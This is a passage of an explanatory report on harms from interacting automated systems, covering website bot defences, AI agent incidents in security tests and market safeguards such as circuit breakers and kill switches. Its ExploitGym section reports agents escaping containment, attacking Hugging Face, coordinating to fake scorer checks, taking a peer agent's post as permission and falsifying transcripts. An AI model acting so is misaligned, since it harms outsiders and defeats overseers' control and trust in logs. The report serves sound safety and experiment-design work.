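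Other website owners use programs such as Anubis, a free tool released in January 2025, which makes every visitor's browser solve a small calculation before showing the page. GNOME, an open-source software project, reported that only about 3% of some 81,000 requests got past Anubis in two and a half hours. The other 97% may not all have been bots, because Anubis also stops people whose browsers can't run the calculation.

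The calculation delays some visitors more than others. Suppose a reader's old phone needs two seconds to complete it and a crawler's server needs a tenth of a second. If the reader wants one page and the crawler uses its pass to copy 1,000, the reader spends 20,000 times as long on the calculation per page. A million such readers would wait about 556 hours in total. If the owner makes the calculation harder, the difference in seconds between the phone and the server grows.

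Here the interaction between crawlers and defences enlarged one harm and created another. A crawler that takes too many pages can overload a site that has no defences. But readers meet puzzles, delays and mistaken blocks only because the owner responds to crawlers, and each new crawler disguise gives the owner a reason to inspect visitors more closely. A website could measure this second harm by turning its defences on and off for randomly chosen hours and comparing how many known readers, such as people who have logged in, reach the page they wanted. The schedule would have to be hidden from the crawlers' operators, or they would return when the defences were off.

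### When agents in a test attacked an outside company

In July 2026 OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work alone. During the test, they went beyond the environment meant to contain them, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached dozens of its servers and copied a limited amount of internal data, including four private code repositories.

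METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board the agents had made, which held over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

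Those 700 were 58% of the agents on the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, so the participants were at most a few per cent of the total. None of these percentages is the chance that a randomly chosen agent would attack somebody if it found such a board.

Early news reports said that the agents were looking for the test's answers. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how the flags had been obtained as well, so they looked for a way to make a false solution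 pass.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag. That fits METR's view better, since stolen answers would have given those agents little they lacked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, also lists searching for particular solutions among the less common reasons for joining in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents feared a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

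Many of them had been given tasks that probably could not be solved. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents had some awareness that they were outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it because of its goal. Another did not run code on the company's systems until a fellow agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authority to continue. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

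### Did the agents need one another?

An agent acting alone might have done some harm. In May, one had already tried to reach outside material after being given a task it couldn't complete. But the July attack spread because agents copied one another's discoveries, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to do. The evidence best supports the conclusion that interaction greatly strengthened an existing tendency and probably caused the attack on this scale. METR cautions that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them.

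A controlled experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would run the same model in a simulated internet, with solvable or impossible tasks, and with or without a means of communicating:

| Share of agents that attack an outsider (invented) | Working alone | Able to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 0% | 1% |
| Impossible tasks | 4% | 40% |

In this example, impossible tasks start the trouble and communication multiplies it by ten. To measure the effect of communication, though, the researchers would need many separate groups. Agents on the same board influence each other, so 1,200 of them count as one observation of a group, much as the 2010 flash crash is one crash however many traders took part.

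OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. The comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they could do if misused. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff began an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily.

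They found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The paper describes the runs as attempts at two challenges, but the institute's blog post mentions only one.

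| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden | Deliberately open |
| Agents that acted against outsiders | About 700 | At least one in each of 10 runs |
| Communication between agents | Central | Not among the reported findings |
| Known harm outside | One company's servers and data | None |
| From the first such action to detection | At least eight days | At most about three days |

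Ten of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs were independent and alike. Mythos 5 took 17 actions and the other model took two, but these counts don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous, because the comparison depends on how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several actions.

Separate runs in this case went wrong without a shared message board, which shows that agents can threaten outsiders without help from other agents. Out-Law reports that the institute listed five possible contributing factors, including that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but ExploitGym's agents did have instructions about the permitted method and worked hard to get round them.

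### What to settle before an experiment

**Affected outsiders.** The map described earlier should include everyone the test could reach, even those it isn't meant to reach. OpenAI's agents also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies that had no part in the test. Researchers should use a simulated internet if it can answer their question. Otherwise, they need permission from the owners of the systems involved and a technical barrier around all other systems, since instructions alone have failed.

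A study can also burden outsiders by ordinary means, as when a researcher measuring website defences with a test crawler adds to the sites' traffic. Most sites can easily handle one request a second, but at that rate copying a site of 100,000 pages takes about 28 hours.

**Stopping rules** should name the event that stops the experiment, who can stop it and who can restart it. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened without such rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure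 to act on several warnings.

A calculation shows why the threshold for pausing a test should be low. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, L the loss to everyone if it is and the test continues, and C the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. If a pause costs $50,000 and the possible loss is $5 million, any chance above 1% is enough. The person deciding may instinctively leave outsiders' losses out of L, because the laboratory pays for the pause but not for those losses.

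OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the right default when staff are unsure. But the agents in July sent an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour, so about 300 could go out in that half-hour. An automatic pause, like those on trading exchanges, would avoid the wait but cause more interruptions.

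Experiment logs must be complete, and the systems under test must not be able to change them. METR received about 1,300 agent transcripts. Most had small gaps, none gave the time of each action, and in at least 96 the agents had falsified what some of their own commands appeared to do. The falsifications that investigators found were only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by sending a timestamped copy of every action to a separate machine that the agents can't reach.

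The AI Cyber Challenge had a milder version of the same problem. Its organisers designed their records for live scoring, and teams chose what to upload, so Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system missed a flaw because it lacked the skill or because it crashed.

Experimenters need separate plans for disclosing software flaws and reporting incidents. The organisers of the 2025 final privately reported the real flaws found there to the software's maintainers, and withheld details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. An outsider under attack can't wait that long. Hugging Face discovered and announced its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with the test and told Hugging Face. Experimenters should have contacts at the organisations their test might reach, and should warn them while the cause is still uncertain.

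Outside investigators also need to agree their terms beforehand. The Decoder reports that METR wants such inquiries to cover how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. Its own inquiry covered neither. OpenAI set the dates, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. If a laboratory agrees the scope and the right to publish before a test begins, investigators won't have to negotiate these while the company is dealing with an attack.

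## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

The right safeguard depends on the pattern of harm. A five-minute halt can interrupt a feedback loop, but it won't stop two retailers' pricing programs from keeping prices high together. Every safeguard also gives the systems something new to react to.

| Pattern | Safeguard | How it should help | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Circuit breakers and price limits | They give slower buyers time to arrive | Traders may rush to sell before a halt |
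| Speed race | Batch auctions and speed bumps | They shrink the reward for arriving first | The race may move to another exchange |
| Faults, and exploitation of a system's rule | Testing and pre-trade limits | They block orders outside set bounds | They can block legitimate orders |
| Herding, a feedback loop in which many systems act alike | Varied models, or a market-wide stop | They keep systems from all selling at once | A stop traps people who need to sell |
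| Tacit collusion | Joint tests and slower repricing | They expose or weaken instant price matching | Prices also follow real costs more slowly |

### Circuit breakers and price limits

A *circuit breaker* halts trading after a large price move. A *price limit* forbids trades outside a certain price range but lets trading continue within it. In May 2010, the futures price began to rise after a five-second halt, but one case can't show that the halt caused the recovery.

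US exchanges now combine the two for individual shares. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, or 10% at the busiest times of day. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, exchanges stop trading in the share for five minutes. Another rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. It was triggered on four days in March 2020.

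The rules for individual shares had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of the 471 were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and can be traded like shares. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. When shares in the basket are halted, arbitrage becomes risky, so market makers offer less for the fund or withdraw.

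One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell by about 26% at its worst, while the index fell by just over 5%. Trading halts can't fully explain the gap, because SPY, another fund tracking the index, held the same shares and fell by only about 8%. But halts could delay a recovery. Suppose a fund with holdings worth $95 a share reopens at $75 because there are few buyers. With a 10% limit, it can at first trade no higher than $82.50, so it may halt again on its way back to $95. The exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen, using an auction whose permitted price range widens if buy and sell orders don't match.

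Traders may also rush to act before a halt, which researchers call the *magnet effect*. A fund that has to raise cash today might wait after a 4% fall but sell at once after a 6% fall, for fear that a halt at 7% will lock it in. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) tested for it in Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7% a day. The study found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of this at the lower one, so it gives limited support to the fear about panic selling.

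China's experience in January 2016 is harder to interpret. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors already had reasons to sell that week, so nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the rule, but the small gap between the two thresholds gave anyone still holding shares a strong reason to sell before the market closed.

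Pausing trading in a single share has mixed effects. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders settle on a new price, but that prices were more volatile and spreads wider afterwards. A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time. In the simulation where language-model agents sold on a false headline, five minutes would have been long enough to check the story, but agents that never check would sell when trading resumed.

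### Batch auctions

Speed races happen because exchanges handle messages one at a time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treating them as simultaneous, and matching them at a single price.

Take the market maker whose offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.005 became stale when their value jumped to £10.04. Suppose it needs 150 microseconds to cancel and its fastest rivals need 50 microseconds to send an order. In a continuous market, the rivals can always trade against the stale offer before it is cancelled. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, they can do so only if the news arrives between 150 and 50 microseconds before the auction closes, which happens one time in a thousand.

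Even then, the rivals gain little. If five of them each want the 1,000 shares, they bid the price up to nearly £10.04 because the highest bids win. The market maker receives that price and loses almost nothing.

Budish and colleagues also offer evidence that faster technology doesn't end the races. They studied price gaps between the E-mini and the SPY fund. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, so traders had to be faster to exploit it, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

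There is much less evidence from working exchanges. Since 2015 one large European exchange has run short batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but traders choose which to use. Cautious investors may choose the auctions, so a simple comparison of costs would not separate the effect of the auctions from differences between the people who use each system. Taiwan's exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. The switch suggests that some exchanges and investors value trading immediately, though Taiwan's auctions were not designed to stop microsecond races.

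An auction delays every trade slightly, so a trader who wants to hedge in another market doesn't immediately know whether the first trade went through. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to adopt a design that makes speed less valuable.

### Speed bumps

A *speed bump* delays messages on their way to the exchange. IEX, an American exchange, sends them through a long coil of cable that adds 350 microseconds. This protects orders whose prices automatically follow the market, because the exchange can update those prices before the delayed messages arrive. Delaying every message equally doesn't help a market maker with a stale offer, because its cancellation is delayed as long as the orders trying to take the offer.

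Other speed bumps delay only orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers time to cancel their quotes. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced one in September 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha avoided many losing trades, while trading costs rose on other exchanges.

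An investor buying 3,000 shares could run into this problem by sending an order for 1,000 shares at £10.005 to each of three exchanges. Two of the orders trade immediately. The market maker on the third exchange sees those trades during the delay and raises its price to £10.015, so the investor pays £10 more. The delay was supposed to protect market makers from faster rivals, but here it let one raise its price for an ordinary customer.

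*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) studied the same change and found no evidence that it affected trading costs in the Canadian market as a whole. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study can fully isolate the delay's effect. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay at an American exchange because the exchange had not shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

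### Testing and pre-trade limits

US Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The checks must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them every year.

The rule already applied when Knight Capital's faulty server sent millions of unwanted orders in 2012. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

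A test that compared the shares bought or sold with the number the customer had ordered would have caught Knight's faulty server as soon as it exceeded its first order, however busy the market was. This would have been better than an automatic shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute, which Chiodo and Müller suggest could have saved the firm. That shutoff would also have stopped Knight on ordinary days. According to the SEC's order, the affected system normally handled at least 1% of US share trading, which would have been about $5 million a minute if the market traded $200 billion a day.

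The EU's rules on algorithmic trading go further, requiring firms to test a program before using it, check that it still works under stress, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026.

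Controls can block most of a mistaken order and still let through enough to move prices. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the other $189 billion to a program that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices briefly fell. A pop-up window had shown 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. A limit that blocks an order is therefore much stronger than a warning that can be dismissed by the person who made the mistake.

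Neither kind of limit detects many individually reasonable orders arriving together. In the false-headline simulation, each agent held shares worth $30,000. A limit of $100,000 per order would have allowed every sale, though 200 agents could together sell $6 million of a thinly traded share within minutes.

Firms have to test programs together to find that danger before deployment. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Kitco (2024), he wanted traders to test AI models extensively against each other and make the models follow the spirit of regulation as well as its letter. Testers could also use a joint test to look for tacit collusion. They would force one program to cut its price or trade more, then watch whether the other programs' responses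 made the change unprofitable.

Tests of this kind may become more important as firms find it harder to explain their models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants from regulated firms no longer thought it practical to rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms stood to gain from lighter validation, but their point about complex models is reasonable. A firm can test its own program alone, but a joint test requires competitors to share their programs or a regulator to host them.

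### How central bankers' views changed

In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at present from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk and said the job was to monitor, then respond if necessary. In January 2026 the MPs' committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected the criticism and pointed to its simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

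In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents could make market stress worse if they responded alike to the same triggers. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Competition would make that difficult, because an agent that holds its shares to steady a falling market will lose money to one that sells first.

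Breeden was cautious about a market-wide stop and only listed it as something the research could examine, though the headline of Computer Weekly's report, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, could suggest a plan. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

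By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). That month, the FPC assessed agents at different institutions that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

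Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made similar points in Milan on 16 November. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he listed herding, manipulation and collusion among the dangers. A year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*, he had raised the possibility of AI systems destabilising markets by trading with one another. TNOnline's *Fed* reports that in Milan he added that customers' agents could move deposits between banks at high speed. Halting share trading would not slow such a bank run.

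These warnings are about what could happen, so they are consistent with Hall's October 2025 statement about what the Bank could see then. Adoption has since grown, but much of it is still cautious. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Breeden, too, had said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

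CNA also reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. This is weak evidence about trading, because their worries included cyberattacks, debt and a fall in AI companies' earnings. The evidence for a new safeguard therefore still comes mainly from simulations, such as the European Central Bank's experiment, and from older crashes.

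### What a market-wide stop would need

A stop aimed at faulty AI would need several things that existing circuit breakers lack or have only in part:

- **A trigger.** Price falls are easy to measure but don't reveal their cause. A trigger based on AI activity would require exchanges to know which orders come from AI. EU rules already make firms identify the algorithm behind an order, but that label also covers simple programs with fixed rules.
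- **Common coverage.** In 2010 the futures market paused while shares kept falling. A stop would have to cover linked markets, including those in other countries, or selling would move to whichever stayed open.
- **Authority.** Somebody must have the legal power to stop every market involved. A committee would be too slow to catch a fast crash, so the stop would have to be automatic, with people deciding when to restart.
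- **A way to reopen.** Traders need time to correct or withdraw their orders, followed by an auction that finds a new price.

Stopping only the AI systems could make a fall in prices worse. Suppose AI agents want to sell 800 shares and buy 900, while everyone else wants to sell 700 and buy 300. There are 300 more shares for sale than buyers want. Without the agents, that gap grows to 400. Regulators would have to know how much the agents were buying and selling before switching them off.

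People would also try to exploit the stop. Someone who could forge the signal could close a market and demand a ransom, or freeze a price that another contract depended on. A trader with enough money might deliberately push prices to the threshold. Officials could misuse the power by stopping trade to hide bad news or protect a favoured company. Ordinary investors have reason to fear a stop because they may need to sell shares to pay a bill or meet a demand for more collateral. If they expect one, they may sell early and help to cause it.

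### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller propose three safeguards that aren't specific to finance. Governments would keep a register of important algorithmic systems, license the people or companies that build and deploy them, and require automatic shutoffs. Their argument starts from the number of pairs among N systems, which is N × (N − 1) / 2. Halving the number of systems removes about three-quarters of the pairs. For example, going from 100 systems to 50 reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 1,225.

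Chiodo and Müller accept, however, that not every pair of systems interacts. Suppose the 100 systems are spread evenly over ten separate markets. Each market then has 45 pairs, making 450 in total. Removing 50 systems by halving every market leaves 100 pairs, a fall of 78%, while removing 50 by emptying five markets leaves 225, a fall of 50%. A regulator should therefore look for systems that share a market instead of trying to reduce the total number of systems.

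Chiodo and Müller extend the calculation from removing systems to "dealing with" them, and estimate that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of collisions. The estimate assumes that a pair is safe if either system in it is safe. They point to the two booksellers, where one seller's decision to stop was enough to end the spiral. But stopping can do harm in a falling market. On 6 May 2010, many share-trading programs paused to protect their owners, and without them some other people's orders traded at a cent. An automatic shutoff in each program could have the same effect, so tests should include many shutoffs happening at once.

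Fewer systems may also be more alike. If 100 firms use independent programs and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that half fail together is practically zero. If 50 firms rent the same program, with the same failure rate, all 50 may fail together on 1% of days. Licensing could lead more small firms to share a program if renting an approved one were cheaper than getting their own approved.

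In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry and academic group convened by the Bank and the FCA raise the concern that outside suppliers can change their AI products at short notice, leaving many firms exposed to the same risk. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports a related argument, that human traders make different decisions partly because each can handle only some of the available information. AI systems with fewer such limits might reach the same conclusions and all trade in the same direction. A register of each system's underlying model, supplier and data feed would show regulators where these risks could arise.

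The drawback of a public register is that anyone who knows a program's rule can exploit it, as Enron did with electricity prices. Chiodo and Müller recognise that companies would object to revealing trade secrets, and suggest registering only the riskiest systems. A confidential register would reduce both problems but wouldn't help a developer find out what else is running in the same market.

Incident reports could fill part of that gap. According to Legal 500, the FCA will apply its existing reporting rules for major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses. A licence identifies who is responsible, but only reports from both sides of an interaction can show that two individually acceptable systems caused trouble together.

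### A trial of a safeguard

Suppose an exchange wants to know whether batch auctions reduce the cost of trading. It could try them on 200 shares over a year:

1. Record three months of ordinary trading in all 200 shares.
2. Divide the shares at random into four groups of 50. Switch one group to batch auctions after three months, another after six and a third after nine. Leave the last group unchanged as a comparison.
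3. Publish the measures, the analysis and the rules for stopping before the first switch.

The comparison group separates the effect of the auctions from everything else that happens during the year. If the cost of a £1 million trade falls from £317 to £280 in the first group and from £317 to £300 in the comparison group, the auctions saved an estimated £20, not £37. The SEC began a similar experiment in 2016, when it changed the minimum price step for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and kept others as a comparison.

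The trial can still mislead if fast traders move from the auctions to the unchanged shares and make those more expensive to trade. To detect this, the exchange could switch a quarter of the shares in some industries to auctions and three-quarters in others. If trading costs for the unchanged shares rise more in the industries where more shares switched, some of the harm has moved to the unchanged shares. The exchange should also collect prices from rival exchanges, since the Canadian speed bump may have raised costs there.

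The main measures should describe what happens to outsiders, such as pension funds and small investors. The spread alone isn't enough, because a fund that saves £53 on a £1 million purchase loses £400 if it fails to buy a fifth of it before the price rises by 0.2%. The trial should therefore count unfilled orders and delays as well as prices. Similarly, a trial of a ticket seller's new filter would use it for some concerts and not others, and count how many fans bought at the original price and how many genuine buyers the filter rejected.

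A trial also can't prove that a safeguard prevents rare disasters. If 250 trading days pass without a crash, the true chance could still be as high as about 1.2% a day, or three crashes a year. For circuit breakers, researchers have to supplement trials with simulations and measurements of more common events, such as how prices move as they approach a limit.

Finally, the trial must run long enough for the other systems to adapt. Researchers can plot the effect week by week instead of reporting one average, and ask firms to record when they change their programs. They should look for orders bunching just before each auction closes or, in a trial of order limits, just below the maximum size. If the saving is £20 in the first month and £5 in the sixth, the traders have probably found a way round the auctions. The exchange could then return a randomly chosen part of each group to continuous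 trading. If costs there are then higher than in the comparison group, the traders' new methods may be doing harm that couldn't be seen while the auctions were running.
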